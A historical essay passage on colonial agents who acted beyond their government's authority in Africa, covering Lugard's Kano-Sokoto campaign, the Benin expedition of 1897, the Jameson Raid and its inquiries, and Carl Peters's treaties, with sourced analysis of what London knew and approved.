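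Captain J. R. L. Macdonald, who had been surveying a railway route to the lake, held a separate inquiry into the fighting and put much of the blame on Lugard. Lugard disputed his findings, and ministers did not publish them. Even if Macdonald was right, Lugard's conduct at Mengo does not make the protectorate an unauthorized conquest. Ministers had two years to leave Buganda and chose to stay, and Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* does not list Uganda among its cases. Lugard contributed mainly by openly turning public opinion in Britain against leaving.

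### Goldie's two wars, one fought and one refused

Sir George Goldie ran the Royal Niger Company, chartered in 1886. Early in 1897 he attacked Nupe and Ilorin, two Muslim emirates near the Niger. His troops took Bida, the capital of Nupe, in late January and Ilorin in mid-February.

London knew that the company's troops had moved before the fighting began. On 9 January Lord Salisbury, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, wrote a despatch explaining why he could not spare soldiers for a war on the kingdom of Benin, further south. One reason was "the absence of the Niger Company's troops in the north of their territories" (quoted in Ryder, *Benin and the Europeans 1485-1897*, 1969). He mentioned this without complaint, so Goldie can hardly have presented him with a fait accompli. The despatch does not show whether Salisbury had approved the campaign in advance, or how much Goldie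 had told him about its aims.

The company had good reason to avoid surprising the government, because men from Rhodes's chartered company had invaded the Transvaal just over a year earlier. A March 1896 note in the Niger Company's papers, catalogued by the Bodleian Libraries, links the "fate of Govt. by Charter" in public opinion to the trial that followed.

Goldie deposed the emir of Nupe, Abubakr, and enthroned a rival, Muhammadu. According to Johnston's *The Fulani Empire of Sokoto* (1967), Lugard had to depose Abubakr again and reinstate Muhammadu in 1901.

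In Borgu, west of the Niger, the minister in London was more aggressive than Goldie or Lugard. Lugard had gone there for Goldie in 1894 and signed a treaty at Nikki shortly before a French expedition arrived, but French troops still occupied much of the region in 1897. Joseph Chamberlain, now Colonial Secretary, wanted the company's soldiers to resist them. Goldie was unwilling, so Chamberlain raised a government force, the West African Frontier Force, and put Lugard in command, with orders to set up posts next to the French ones. Lugard disliked the plan because he thought it dangerous, but he carried it out. Britain and France divided Borgu by agreement in June 1898.

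Goldie was no more peaceful by nature than Frere, but the Treasury had paid for Frere's war. A war with France would have cost Goldie's shareholders money, on behalf of a government that was already thinking of ending his charter. Nupe was a weaker opponent, and the company could expect some profit from defeating it.

### Phillips asks to depose the Oba

Benin lay in the Niger Coast Protectorate, which the Foreign Office ran. Its king, the Oba Ovonramwen, had accepted a treaty of protection in 1892 but still controlled his kingdom's trade and closed its markets when he chose. Ralph Moor, a protectorate official, wanted to remove him. In November 1894, while his superior, Sir Claude Macdonald, was on leave, Moor was preparing an expedition. Macdonald returned on 5 December and stopped it.

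Moor became consul-general in 1896 and asked again that June. According to Ryder, the Foreign Office conceded in a minute on his request that the king might have to be dealt with, but "at our own time", and Salisbury told Moor to persevere with "pacific means". Sir Charles Dilke, a Liberal member of Parliament, had already asked in the Commons on 1 May whether the government sanctioned the operations reportedly planned against Benin, according to Hansard.

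British visitors had given Ovonramwen grounds for suspicion. In 1894 an agent of the Royal Niger Company, MacTaggart, arrived in Benin City with an armed escort. He later claimed he had gone there by mistake, which Ryder finds hard to believe. A year later Major Copland-Crawford, one of Moor's officials, got as far as the river port of Ughoton, also with armed men. In September 1896 the Oba told messengers from the Itsekiri, coastal traders who dealt with his kingdom, that these visits had made him afraid to receive another officer. Moor treated refusals like this as proof that peaceful methods had failed. Major Ewart, of the neighbouring colony of Lagos, thought that "patience and presents" would open the country and that force would only stiffen the Oba's resistance.

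When Moor went on leave that autumn, he left James Phillips, an inexperienced young official who shared his views, in charge of the protectorate. On 16 November Phillips asked London for permission to depose the Oba in February. He proposed to take 400 soldiers, two field guns and a Maxim, and wanted the answer by cable. In a private letter he added that the protectorate needed the revenue that trade with Benin would bring.

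The Foreign Office asked Moor, who was in London, to comment on the request, though Phillips was repeating Moor's own plan. Moor supported it, suggested adding a gunboat and marines, and offered to sail by the next boat to direct the operation himself. Salisbury still refused. On 8 January 1897 he cabled that the operation must be "postponed to another year" because the colonies could not supply enough troops.

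By then Phillips had been dead for four days. He had sent the Oba word that he was coming with eight or nine other white men, and set out soon after his messenger. The Oba asked him to wait a month, until a religious festival was over, and then to bring only one Itsekiri chief with him. The Itsekiri chief Dogho warned Phillips of the danger, but he continued with eight other Britons and more than two hundred carriers. Benin troops ambushed them on the road from Ughoton on 4 January and killed most of the carriers and all but two of the Britons.

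Phillips did not carry out the plan he was awaiting an answer on. He took no troops and even sent back the constabulary's uniformed band so that the party would look less military. Docherty (2023), in *Blood and Bronze as history in public discourse*, calls the mission unauthorized. George Curzon, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons on 21 January that officials had a duty to visit the different parts of their district, but had not sought the government's approval for this visit (Hansard). This was accurate about the unarmed visit, but Curzon did not mention that Phillips had asked permission to overthrow the king, or that ministers had objected mainly to the timing.

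Nobody knows why Phillips went. Ryder suggests that he expected London to refuse the expedition and wanted at least the credit for making the Oba receive him while Moor was away. This fits his position as a temporary stand-in with little time to make a name for himself. Some of the evidence for this explanation is thin, including a later report that he had talked late one night in a club about leading an expedition.

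Most of the evidence from the Benin side comes from a trial that Moor held in September 1897. Chief Obakhavbaye testified that the Oba had told his chiefs to let the white men come and to find out whether they wanted war, but that the chiefs had rejected his advice. Phillips's guide, Omoregboma, said he had knelt before the commander of the ambush and begged him to spare the party. Witnesses before a British court had strong reasons to clear their king and themselves. But the Oba had avoided confrontation for years, and if the testimony is true, Moor and Phillips had been trying to remove one of the few people in Benin City who argued against fighting.

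News of the ambush reached London on 10 January, and the government quickly ordered the war it had put off two days before. Its forces came from as far away as the Cape and the Mediterranean. According to a despatch in The London Gazette, they entered Benin City on 18 February, 39 days after the news arrived. They found the remains of many human sacrifices and carried off thousands of brass and ivory works, now known as the Benin Bronzes. Ovonramwen surrendered in August, and Moor sent him into exile, where he died in 1914.

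Phillips had taken no territory, but his death brought about the conquest that Moor had tried for two years to get approved. Anderson's list leaves out Benin as well as Uganda. Omitting Benin is consistent with his rule, because ministers ordered the attack, but the list therefore misses agents who provoke a war and leave the government to fight it.

Phillips's failure also gave the British public a simple story about the massacre of an unarmed mission. For decades the best-known account of the campaign was by its intelligence officer, Reginald Bacon, whose book Docherty calls "highly partial and notably racist". Docherty presents his own book as the authoritative replacement, but his criticism is fair because Bacon had helped to plan the invasion.

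### What Lugard did not tell London

Britain took over the Niger Company's territory in January 1900 and made Lugard High Commissioner of the northern part. Most of it belonged to emirates whose Fulani rulers recognized the Sultan of Sokoto as their overlord. Within two and a half years Lugard had sent troops into Kontagora, Nupe, Adamawa, Bauchi and Bornu, and had posted a Resident (a British official at a ruler's court) with a garrison to Zaria. He usually explained these moves to the Sultan, Abdu, only afterwards, if at all. Kano and Sokoto were the main states still outside his control.

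By midsummer 1902 Lugard's senior officers knew he intended to march on Kano and Sokoto in the coming dry season, but the Colonial Office did not. Lugard had the telegraph, which Hicks Beach had lacked in 1878, and could get a coded message to London in a day or two. A despatch took about a month; one he wrote on 16 August, printed in *The London Gazette* under the heading *Despatch relating to Field Operations*, arrived on 13 September.

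Lugard hinted at his plans in his despatches. In a letter of 7 October about the commission that was to mark out the border with French territory, he wrote that he might have to "visit Sokoto with a strong force". On 21 November he included new provinces of Sokoto, Kano and Katsina in his budget for the following year, and noted briefly that a crisis with the Sultan could not be put off much longer. Johnston, who worked from the Colonial Office files, thinks Lugard hoped that nobody would notice these hints, and nobody did notice the first.

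| What Lugard knew | When he knew it | When London learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| The Sultan had sent a letter refusing all dealings except war | May 1902 | About January 1903 |
| He was going to march on Kano | Summer 1902 | 5 December 1902, from the press |
| The Sultan had died | October 1902 | 19 January 1903 |

Lugard called the Sultan's letter of May 1902 a declaration of war and made it one of his main arguments for going to war. The original has disappeared. Its translator was Captain Abadie, the Resident at Zaria and the keenest advocate of a campaign, and one historian has suggested that Abadie mistranslated an older letter or invented this one. Johnston thinks that goes too far. The letter begins by refusing to let any of Lugard's people live in the Sultan's country, although Lugard had never asked for this. Lugard's deputy, William Wallace, had asked in 1901 for permission to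 station a Resident in Sokoto, and Johnston argues that the Sultan was probably answering him. If so, Lugard presented the refusal of a specific request as unprovoked hostility.

On 3 October a Fulani official at Keffi, the Magaji, killed the British Resident there, Captain Moloney, and fled to Kano, where the emir welcomed him. This gave Lugard a pretext for war. Sultan Abdu, whose hostility had been Lugard's reason for giving up on negotiation, died on 9 October, but Lugard did not write to the new Sultan, Attahiru, to reopen talks. He first mentioned Abdu's death to London in passing, in a despatch dated 19 December.

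### Eight weeks of telegrams

On 5 December 1902 the London papers carried a Reuter report of preparations at Zaria for an attack on Kano. Chamberlain was travelling in Natal, so his deputy, Lord Onslow, was in charge. Four days later Dilke raised the matter in the Commons. He said that Britain had stopped paying the Sultan the roughly £1,500 a year promised by the Niger Company, and asked what had been done to settle matters peacefully. Austen Chamberlain, answering for his father, replied that the Sultan had never recognized the transfer of the company's rights to the Crown. Dilke then asked him to confirm that there was no present intention of attacking Kano. "That is my understanding," Austen Chamberlain said, according to Hansard (1902). He believed the troops were there only to protect the boundary commissioners.

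On 10 December the Colonial Office telegraphed Lugard for an outline of his plans. He replied on the 12th that Kano had completed its preparations for provoking war, and referred the office to three despatches for the rest. Officials soon found little relevant in two of them. The third was still at sea, and they waited for it, assuming that it would explain everything. One civil servant suspected that Lugard was following "his favourite policy of keeping silence until the coup has been made".

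Onslow weakened his own position in his next telegram, on 19 December. He said that the government was anxious to avoid military operations in West Africa, but gave Lugard full discretion to undertake them if he judged them necessary for defence. On the 23rd Lugard admitted that he was planning to march on Kano. He argued that he could not hesitate now because news of his own troop movements had spread throughout the protectorate, and hesitation would look like fear and endanger the loyalty of other rulers. On the 24th Onslow told him that London must have the information before any expedition started, which was the closest London came to forbidding the march.

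Chamberlain, who had attacked Frere in 1879 for going to war without waiting for the government's assent, cabled his conditional approval from Natal on 28 December. The force had to be strong enough, and Lugard had to have good grounds for expecting an attack. Onslow asked Lugard to confirm only that the force was strong enough. He seems to have thought the second condition already met, because Lugard had passed on a report from Abadie that the emir of Kano had set out to attack Zaria in late October and turned back only when he heard of the Sultan's death.

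Johnston found no evidence for Abadie's story. The emir, Aliyu, had written to Sokoto that the best course was for all true Muslims to leave the country. Alder Burdon, another of Lugard's Residents, had reported in April that an envoy from Kano insisted the emir wanted peace. But Lugard liked Abadie and thought him well informed, so he sent Abadie's version to London.

Onslow gave the government's consent on 8 January 1903. He admitted that its information was "not so complete as they could have wished". The consent rested on Lugard's opinion that the emir was preparing to attack Zaria and that every means of reaching a peaceful settlement had been exhausted. Both claims were wrong. When the emir left Kano on 2 January with half his fighting men, he was going to Sokoto to pay his respects, and Lugard had made no approach to the new Sultan.

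Lugard did not respond to these conditions. He argued instead about London's choice of commander, Brigadier-General Kemball, and about whether to mobilize reserves elsewhere in West Africa. Onslow finally authorized the advance on 19 January. The despatch that mentioned the Sultan's death reached London the same day.

The troops left Zaria on 29 January, 55 days after the Reuter report. London had a working telegraph and could have ordered Lugard to wait until it knew more. The telegrams suggest that Whitehall hardly tried to constrain him, although History Today's *The Fall of Kano* describes the Colonial Office as opposed to force and unable to constrain Lugard. Johnston concludes that ministers would probably never have sanctioned the expedition if Lugard had consulted them properly. He may be right, but Onslow had granted Lugard discretion even before Lugard admitted his plans, on little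 more than a claim that Kano was dangerous.

### From Kano to Sokoto

On 3 February a British force of 839 men blew in one of Kano's gates and took the city with very few losses. Kano had eleven miles of walls and thirteen gates, and with the emir away there were too few defenders to man them. The Spectator (1903) put the defenders' dead at three hundred. It listed the campaign's aims as checking slave-raiding, protecting Zaria and the boundary commissioners, and punishing the emir for sheltering Moloney's killer. London had consented largely because the emir was supposed to be planning an attack, but the list did not explicitly mention such an attack.

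Lugard now behaved oddly. His original orders had covered Sokoto as well as Kano, as Kemball's report in The London Gazette confirms. After Kano fell, he expected the Sultan to give in. He told Kemball to secure the city and avoid unnecessary attacks, and made any further advance on Sokoto Kemball's sole responsibility. Kemball feared that his enemies were joining forces and marched on 16 February. Lugard criticized the decision in letters to his wife but did nothing to stop him.

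Lugard had left a political decision to Kemball, a soldier, and given him much the same freedom that London had given Lugard. Johnston suspects that Lugard had partly lost his nerve and wanted Kemball to share the blame for any failure. Illness is a more ordinary explanation for at least some of this, since Kemball wrote in another passage of his report in The London Gazette that it had detained Lugard at Zaria.

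Ministers did not object to the wider campaign. On 23 February Austen Chamberlain told the Commons that Lugard had authority to send troops to Katsina and, if necessary, Sokoto (Hansard, 1903).

The Sultan had meanwhile received a letter offering him peace if he accepted a Resident and a garrison and helped to catch the Magaji. He replied that he had summoned his advisers and would write again when they had decided, but the British kept marching. Attahiru preferred emigration, but his religious scholars ruled that the Commander of the Faithful could not willingly submit to a Christian power. Their ruling is some evidence against Johnston's view that Lugard might have avoided the war by negotiating, because a Resident at Sokoto would have raised the same religious objection in peacetime. But the scholars gave their ruling as an army approached, and nobody had put the question to them in October.

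On 15 March the British set up four machine guns outside Sokoto and broke the Sultan's army before its cavalry could reach them. Lugard arrived on the 19th and telegraphed that the city had fallen "after feeble resistance". Joseph Chamberlain, back from South Africa, read the telegram to the Commons on 30 March. According to Hansard (1903), he said the House would feel that "this most important expedition has been admirably carried out".

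Anderson counts Nigeria as an unauthorized conquest but dates it to March 1900. The 1903 campaign would not qualify under his rule, because ministers approved it in advance, though on false information. Attahiru escaped from the battlefield and travelled east with a growing crowd of followers, but British troops killed him at Burmi in July 1903. London restrained Lugard more firmly between 1904 and 1906.

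## The Jameson Raid and its official inquiries

Lugard withheld information that the Colonial Office wanted, but seven years earlier, if the cables of Cecil Rhodes's agent in London are accurate, the Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, had asked not to be told what Rhodes was planning. Rhodes planned to overthrow the government of the Transvaal, the Boer republic that held the Witwatersrand goldfield. The attempt ended on 2 January 1896, when Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor who administered Rhodes's territories further north, and a column of company police surrendered to the Boers.

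A court in London and committees of two parliaments then examined the raid, and Rhodes alone answered more than two thousand questions. Few cases of this kind have left so much sworn evidence, though several witnesses said less than they knew.

### The war of 1893

Rhodes's company had occupied Mashonaland in 1890 without fighting the Ndebele king, Lobengula. In July 1893 Ndebele raiders attacked Shona villagers near Fort Victoria, a settler town, and Jameson's police drove the raiders off, killing several. Jameson then raised a volunteer army by promising each man a farm of about 6,000 acres, gold claims and a share of captured cattle. In October his columns, armed with Maxim guns, marched on Lobengula's capital, Bulawayo, and took it on 4 November. Lobengula fled and died soon afterwards, and the British government let the company rule his kingdom.

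The war against the Ndebele gave Jameson good reason to conclude that a few hundred mounted men could win a war in weeks and keep the profits. But it was a poor guide to the Transvaal, whose citizens were mounted riflemen fighting on ground they knew. In July 1897 the Liberal politician Philip Stanhope told the Commons that, according to an official report, the company had confiscated the Ndebele's cattle and ran a system that was practically slavery (Hansard).

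### What each man had authorized

President Paul Kruger of the Transvaal refused the vote to most of the Uitlanders, the foreigners who had come for the gold. Rhodes and his business partner Alfred Beit were paying to turn their discontent into a revolution. In mid-October 1895 the conspirators met at Rhodes's house near Cape Town. According to Le Roux's *The Jameson Raid*, a Cape Town thesis written about fifty years later, they agreed that the Uitlanders would rise, seize the arsenal at Pretoria and hold Johannesburg, and that Jameson would march in from the border to help them. The British High Commissioner, Sir Hercules Robinson, would then travel to Pretoria to mediate.

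| | Position in 1895 | What he had authorized | What he said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlain | Colonial Secretary | The transfer to the company of a border strip and of Britain's Bechuanaland police | He had known nothing of the plot |
| Robinson | High Commissioner | The movement of company police to the border | Rhodes had deceived him |
| Rhodes | Prime minister of the Cape and head of the company | A march in support of a rising | Jameson had started without his authority |
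| Jameson | Company administrator | The march itself, without a rising | He had never claimed to have the government's support |

As prime minister of a British colony, Rhodes was obliged to warn the High Commissioner of any threat to a neighbouring state, but he was organizing one himself as head of the company. The High Commissioner, Robinson, was an old friend in his seventies with a failing heart. Rhodes had found the previous High Commissioner too independent and had helped to arrange Robinson's return to the post that year.

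### Knowing officially and knowing privately

In October Rhodes described the plan to Sir Graham Bower, Robinson's chief official, and assured him that Chamberlain knew of it. Bower insisted that Rhodes tell Robinson too, and left the two men alone. When Bower raised the matter the next day, Robinson said they should have as little as possible to do with "these damned conspiracies of Rhodes and Chamberlain". He then authorized the police to move. All of this comes from Bower's own account, which he wrote after the affair had ruined his career.

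Bower did not raise the subject again before the raid. He reasoned that Robinson could treat what Rhodes told him as private, but would have to treat the same news from a subordinate as official and act on it.

Chamberlain took the same position in London. Rutherfoord Harris, the company's secretary in South Africa, arrived in July to ask for the Bechuanaland Protectorate, British territory on the Transvaal's western border. Rhodes needed land there for a railway and also wanted a base. On 1 August Harris made what he later called a "guarded allusion" to the value of having police near the border, and Chamberlain stopped him. The Radical politician Henry Labouchere, who heard both men testify, recalled in Hansard that Chamberlain had objected to hearing anything privately that he could not properly hear as a minister.

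Harris cabled Rhodes on 13 August that Chamberlain would do anything to help except hand over the Protectorate, "provided he officially does not know of your plan". But Chamberlain agreed on 6 November to hand over most of it, after bargaining with three Tswana chiefs who had come to London to object. The next day Harris told Rhodes that Chamberlain wanted a decent interval and that Rhodes should "delay fireworks for a fortnight".

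### Hurry, then wait

By December most of the messages were appeals to hurry. The conspirators wrote as if they were launching a company, calling the rising the "flotation" and its supporters "subscribers". Flora Shaw of *The Times*, who later married Lugard, was one of the busiest correspondents. She visited the Colonial Office two or three times a week and had the British South Africa Company's private code.

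| December 1895 | From and to | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | Shaw to Rhodes | Delay is dangerous |
| 17th | Shaw to Rhodes | She has special reason to believe Chamberlain wants it done immediately |
| 20th | Two company directors in London to Rhodes | Hurry, because of trouble over Venezuela |
| 21st | Harris to Jameson | Beit is pressing Johannesburg for an instant flotation |
| 26th | Jameson's brother in Johannesburg to Jameson | It is absolutely necessary to postpone |
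| 27th | Harris to Shaw | Everything is put off until after 6 January |
| 28th | Jameson to the company in Cape Town | He will make his own flotation |

The message of 20 December arose from a choice between two dates for the Uitlander movement. News had just reached London that President Cleveland was claiming a right to settle the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and a quarrel with the United States seemed possible. On the 18th Sir Robert Meade, the senior official at the Colonial Office, suggested that Chamberlain might want the movement postponed for a year or so. His colleague Edward Fairfield thought he could arrange the delay through Rochfort Maguire, one of Rhodes's directors, without compromising Chamberlain.

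Chamberlain answered the same day that the rising should "come at once or be postponed for a year or two at least". He was willing to let Fairfield explain the situation to Maguire, and added that "the responsibility must rest with Rhodes". Maguire told Fairfield it was too late to put the rising off for a year. Fairfield replied that in that case, the sooner it happened the better. Maguire and another director, Earl Grey, cabled Rhodes to hurry. When Bower objected, Rhodes replied that Chamberlain was hurrying him.

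Within three days the option of waiting had dropped out of the message, and men in Africa believed that the British government wanted them to start. The people who relayed the message did not have to invent anything for this to happen. Chamberlain could still say that he had left the decision to others, because he had written that his office had "better abstain even from giving advice".

### Jameson starts

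The leaders in Johannesburg, who called themselves the Reform Committee, were unprepared and divided. Many wanted a reformed republic, not British rule, and they heard that Jameson's men would arrive under the British flag. Rhodes had added to the confusion by letting the committee think he would not force the flag on them, but on 6 November he had cabled Harris that he would not be risking everything "except for the British Flag". By 26 December the committee had decided to wait, and it sent two men to tell Jameson not to move.

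Jameson could justify the raid with a letter. In November he had persuaded the Reform leaders to sign an appeal for him to come and save the women and children of Johannesburg, although the emergency it described did not exist. The Spectator reported that the Cape parliament's committee later found he had obtained the letter four weeks before the date it bore.

Jameson handed in a telegram at Pitsani, on the border, at five in the afternoon on Saturday 28 December, saying that he would go ahead with the help of the letter. It was out for delivery in Cape Town 56 minutes later, but the company's office had closed. The assistant secretary collected it and a second telegram on Sunday morning, about seventeen hours after Jameson had sent the first. Rhodes drafted a reply that "on no account must you move", but the telegraph office at Mafeking had shut for Sunday. Jameson's men crossed the border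 that night, and by Monday morning somebody had cut the wire.

Rhodes's draft is weaker evidence in his favour than it looks. He had known for several days that the rising was fading and had not personally ordered Jameson to stay where he was. Le Roux attributes this to bad health or too much business. But when the line reopened at noon on Monday, Rhodes did not use it to stop Jameson. That day Harris had the letter of invitation cabled to Shaw for publication. A second cable, in Rhodes's name, asked her to tell Chamberlain that Rhodes would "get through all right if he supports me".

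Percy Fitzpatrick, the Reform Committee's secretary, writes in *The Invasion* that Jameson's column left the Protectorate with only 480 men, not the 700 reported, because many refused to go. He adds that troopers who asked whether they were under the Queen's orders were told they would be fighting for the supremacy of the British flag. Fitzpatrick had reason to resent Jameson, but this answer fits what is known of the officers, who could not produce an order from the Queen and did not want to say so.

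A rider from Mafeking overtook the column with Robinson's order to retire, but Jameson ignored it. On 2 January Boer forces surrounded him at Doornkop, west of Johannesburg, and he surrendered. Nobody had risen in Johannesburg, although the Reform Committee had belatedly prepared to defend the town. The Boers found a black trunk belonging to Major Robert White, one of Jameson's officers, which contained the letter, many of the conspirators' telegrams and the books needed to decode them.

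### What the inquiries could compel

The Transvaal government published the telegrams, and *The Times* printed the most revealing ones on 1 May 1896. The company's Cape Town office had destroyed its own copies in January, so without White's trunk the investigators would have had much less evidence.

A committee of the Cape parliament reported first, in July 1896. It could demand telegrams from the colony's telegraph department, and its report and evidence filled 760 pages, according to Hansard. It could not make its two most important witnesses appear, because Rhodes was in Matabeleland, where the Ndebele had risen against the company, and Harris was in England. It also had no authority to investigate ministers in London. Even so, it concluded that Rhodes knew the preparations thoroughly, and that through his three companies he "directed and controlled the combination" that made the raid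 possible.

Kruger handed Jameson and his officers to the British for trial, and in July 1896 a London jury convicted them of preparing a military expedition against a friendly state. Jameson's barrister, Sir Edward Clarke, had seen the messages between London and South Africa. He wrote in his memoirs that he had "definite instructions" to ask nothing that might suggest any British official knew of the preparations. The trial therefore could not show whether anyone in London had encouraged Jameson.

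The House of Commons appointed a select committee of fifteen, which began hearing witnesses in February 1897. Its members included Chamberlain and Hicks Beach, the minister who had failed to restrain Frere in 1878.

The committee could call for papers and punish a witness who refused, but it seldom used these powers. It put 1,283 questions to W. P. Schreiner, a Cape politician who had no part in the plot, and 378 to Beit, who had helped to pay for it. It never questioned Robinson, who was ill. Fairfield, who had dealt with Rhodes's agents, died before he could testify. Chamberlain testified briefly twice and did not produce his December letters to his officials.

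The worst gap was in the cables between Harris and Rhodes. The telegraph company had destroyed its copies of all messages sent before 31 October 1895, and of later ones sent via Durban. Rhodes's solicitor, Bourchier Hawksley, had a full set but refused, on Rhodes's instructions, to hand it over. He admitted that he had shown it to Chamberlain in 1896 and that Rhodes had used the cables to win support for the plan.

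Labouchere wanted the committee to report Hawksley to the House, which could have imprisoned him, but only one other member agreed. According to Hansard, a government member of the committee explained that they thought Rhodes was the right person to proceed against, and that he was in Africa. This was a poor excuse, since Rhodes had given evidence in person for five and a half sessions before the committee let him leave.

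The report appeared in July 1897. According to the press cable *The Raid on the Transvaal*, it condemned Rhodes for organizing an armed insurrection but found that Jameson had entered the Transvaal without Rhodes's authority. It cleared Robinson and accepted that nobody at the Colonial Office had received information that should have revealed the plot. It censured Bower and Francis Newton, the official in charge at Mafeking, for not telling Robinson what they knew. Labouchere wrote his own report, regretting that the committee had not probed the Colonial Office's alleged complicity "to the bottom", according to the West Coast Times' *The Raid Enquiry*.

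The House had also asked the committee to examine how the company governed its territory, but the committee said it had run out of time. On 26 July, Stanhope moved a resolution regretting the report and calling for Hawksley to bring the telegrams to the House. The House rejected the resolution.

### What Chamberlain knew

The dispute about Chamberlain is over whether he knew of, and helped, the plan for Jameson to support a rising. Hardly anyone has argued that he approved the raid itself, in which Jameson marched without a rising to support. Even Labouchere told the Commons that he believed Chamberlain had no knowledge of the raid.

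Chamberlain's biographer J. L. Garvin, who had access to his papers and published extracts from the missing cables in 1934, thought that he had not. In Garvin's view, Chamberlain gave up the border strip for the sake of the railway, though he recognized that police there could be useful if Britain had to intervene. Garvin took the remark about fireworks to be a joke that Harris passed on as a message. Harris was a doubtful witness, and one of the Reform leaders called him an "unmitigated liar". There was also a precedent for placing a force near the border, since in July 1894 the previous High Commissioner, Sir Henry Loch, had gathered police at Mafeking in case of trouble in Johannesburg. But Loch's police belonged to the British government and took their orders from him.

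Chamberlain's tough bargaining is harder to interpret. He made the company give up a promised railway subsidy of £200,000 and take over a police force that cost the government nearly £60,000 a year. Garvin treats the quarrels over terms as a sign that Chamberlain and Rhodes were not working together. Le Roux thinks it more likely that Chamberlain knew how badly Rhodes needed the land by a certain date and used this to raise the price. During the inquiry, Chamberlain suggested that Rhodes had been readier to bargain because he had "some other views". Rhodes said he was afraid Chamberlain had taken advantage of them.

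Le Roux builds much of his case on Bower's papers, which Bower had ordered sealed until 1946. He considers Bower an honest man whom his superiors sacrificed. But Bower told the committee that he had kept Rhodes's secret from Robinson, and later wrote that Robinson had known everything, so one of these accounts is false. A note Bower sent Robinson early on 30 December gives some support to the later one. In it he wrote that Jameson seemed "to have disobeyed Rhodes and taken the bit between his teeth", which would have made little sense to Robinson if he had thought the police were there to guard a railway.

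Le Roux also argues that a false story about Chamberlain would have needed too many liars, since Hawksley, Beit, Maguire and Shaw all seem to have believed it. This argument is less persuasive, because Harris could have exaggerated at the start and the others could have repeated his account in good faith, though some of them also had their own contacts at the Colonial Office.

The best evidence against Chamberlain is in the letters of 18 December, which Garvin himself printed, and it does not depend on Bower or Harris. Lord Selborne, Chamberlain's junior minister, told the committee that the Colonial Office had expected a genuine, spontaneous revolution. But Meade and Fairfield thought that a word to Rhodes's director could delay the revolution by a year, so they must have believed that Rhodes controlled it. Chamberlain was content for them to try to delay it.

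Chamberlain said nearly as much in private. Garvin quotes him telling Meade that he "knew all about the revolution" but not about anything so mad as the raid. He told Shaw that he could hardly say what he had known, and added, "I did not want to know too much". He very probably knew that Rhodes was organizing a rising, and expected Jameson's police to play some part in it. The committee's finding that his office had no foreknowledge of the plot is untenable. It is still uncertain whether he had agreed that the police should fight alongside the rebels, or only that they should support Robinson's mediation afterwards.

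Later historians have disagreed about how severely to judge Chamberlain. Jean van der Poel, who used Bower's papers, concluded in *The Jameson Raid* (1951) that Chamberlain was deeply implicated. Elizabeth Longford, whose mother was his niece, was more lenient in *Jameson's Raid* (1960).

### Who paid for the raid

Jameson received a fifteen-month sentence and served about four months before the government released him because of illness. He was prime minister of the Cape by 1904. His officers served shorter prison terms and lost their commissions. They had pleaded that they honestly believed the "Imperial authorities" had agreed to the march. According to a letter from Meade, Jameson had written that he acted on the telegrams Hawksley held. Jameson testified before the committee that it would have been "quite idiotic" to tell anyone he had the government's support.

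Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape in January 1896 and left the company's board that year, but he was back on it in 1898. Nobody prosecuted him or Beit, and Rhodes remained a member of the Privy Council, the Queen's formal body of advisers. Stanhope objected that Jameson and his men had gone to prison although they were "merely the instruments of Mr. Rhodes".

Bower and Newton had to resign, Bower because he had admitted to some prior knowledge of the plans. The Colonial Office later gave them lesser posts, Bower in Mauritius and Newton in British Honduras.

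The government took away the company's control of its own police and troops, as a speaker in the Commons noted in May 1896 (Hansard), but did not cancel its charter. Bower claimed that the company kept the charter as part of a bargain, and that George Wyndham, a member of the select committee, sailed to Africa in August 1896 to offer it to Rhodes in return for his silence about the cables. Bower is the only source for this, but his account fits what followed. Rhodes withheld the cables, and in the debate on the report Chamberlain praised him and said that the charter would stay.

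### Why London disowned it

Chamberlain turned against the raid before it failed, so its failure explains only part of London's reaction. On the afternoon of 29 December, a few hours before Jameson crossed the border, Chamberlain cabled Robinson that Rhodes would not have his support if the police advanced. He told the inquiry that an article in a financial newspaper had alarmed him, but Fairfield had written to him that Hawksley feared Jameson might act alone. The cable shows that Chamberlain opposed the raid, though Fairfield's knowledge of Hawksley's fears shows how close Chamberlain's officials still were to the plotters.

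He gave his reasons to the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, on 31 December. He called the raid "a flagrant piece of filibustering", meaning a private war on a foreign country. If Britain supported it, he wrote, Germany and other powers could say that Britain had tried to start a revolution in a friendly state and had agreed to an invasion when that failed. He added that he did not think Jameson's force was strong enough to beat the Boers. At the inquiry, however, he claimed more credit for disowning the raid by saying that all the information he had received was that it would succeed.

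The raid carried two of the dangers that Anderson lists in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a war with a regional power and a crisis with another great power. The Transvaal had a treaty with Britain, a citizen army and a sympathizer in Kaiser Wilhelm II. The Kaiser approved plans to land marines and then, on 3 January, sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on repelling the invaders. The telegram cannot have caused Chamberlain's decision, which came earlier, but it shows that the danger of a crisis with Germany was real.

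Jameson also had no conquered territory for ministers to accept or give up, though cheering crowds in London put pressure on them to support him. If Johannesburg had risen, Britain could have stepped in as a peacemaker, and Chamberlain had prepared for that. On 6 December he sent Robinson a private message saying that the rebels could elect their own governor if they accepted the British flag. By Bower's account, Chamberlain cabled again on the 26th with instructions for Robinson's journey to Pretoria.

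On 1 January Chamberlain told Robinson to go to Pretoria anyway, as the plan had intended. By the time Robinson arrived, Jameson was a prisoner, so Robinson had little to bargain with. Johannesburg gave up its weapons. On 15 January Chamberlain telegraphed that there could be no settlement until Kruger addressed the Uitlanders' grievances, which had been the official reason for the rising. Kruger refused, and in October 1899 Britain and the Transvaal went to war.

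## Carl Peters's two expeditions and Berlin's opposite answers

Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* compares two expeditions that the German adventurer Carl Peters led into East Africa. Both times Peters went without his government's support and returned with treaties in which African rulers supposedly gave up their land. Berlin accepted the treaties he made in 1884 and disowned those he made in 1889 and 1890. This comparison is a better test of how far fear of other powers could restrain a government than the Jameson Raid, because Jameson's defeat left London with no gains to keep.

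Peters claimed neighbouring territories for the same government five years apart, so neither his character nor the region's general appeal can explain why Berlin's answers differed. Anderson attributes the difference to geopolitical risk. In 1885 Germany could take the land with little danger of a serious quarrel with Britain, but by 1890 it could not. This explanation is hard to isolate because other things had changed too, including the German emperor and his chancellor.

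### The march into Usagara

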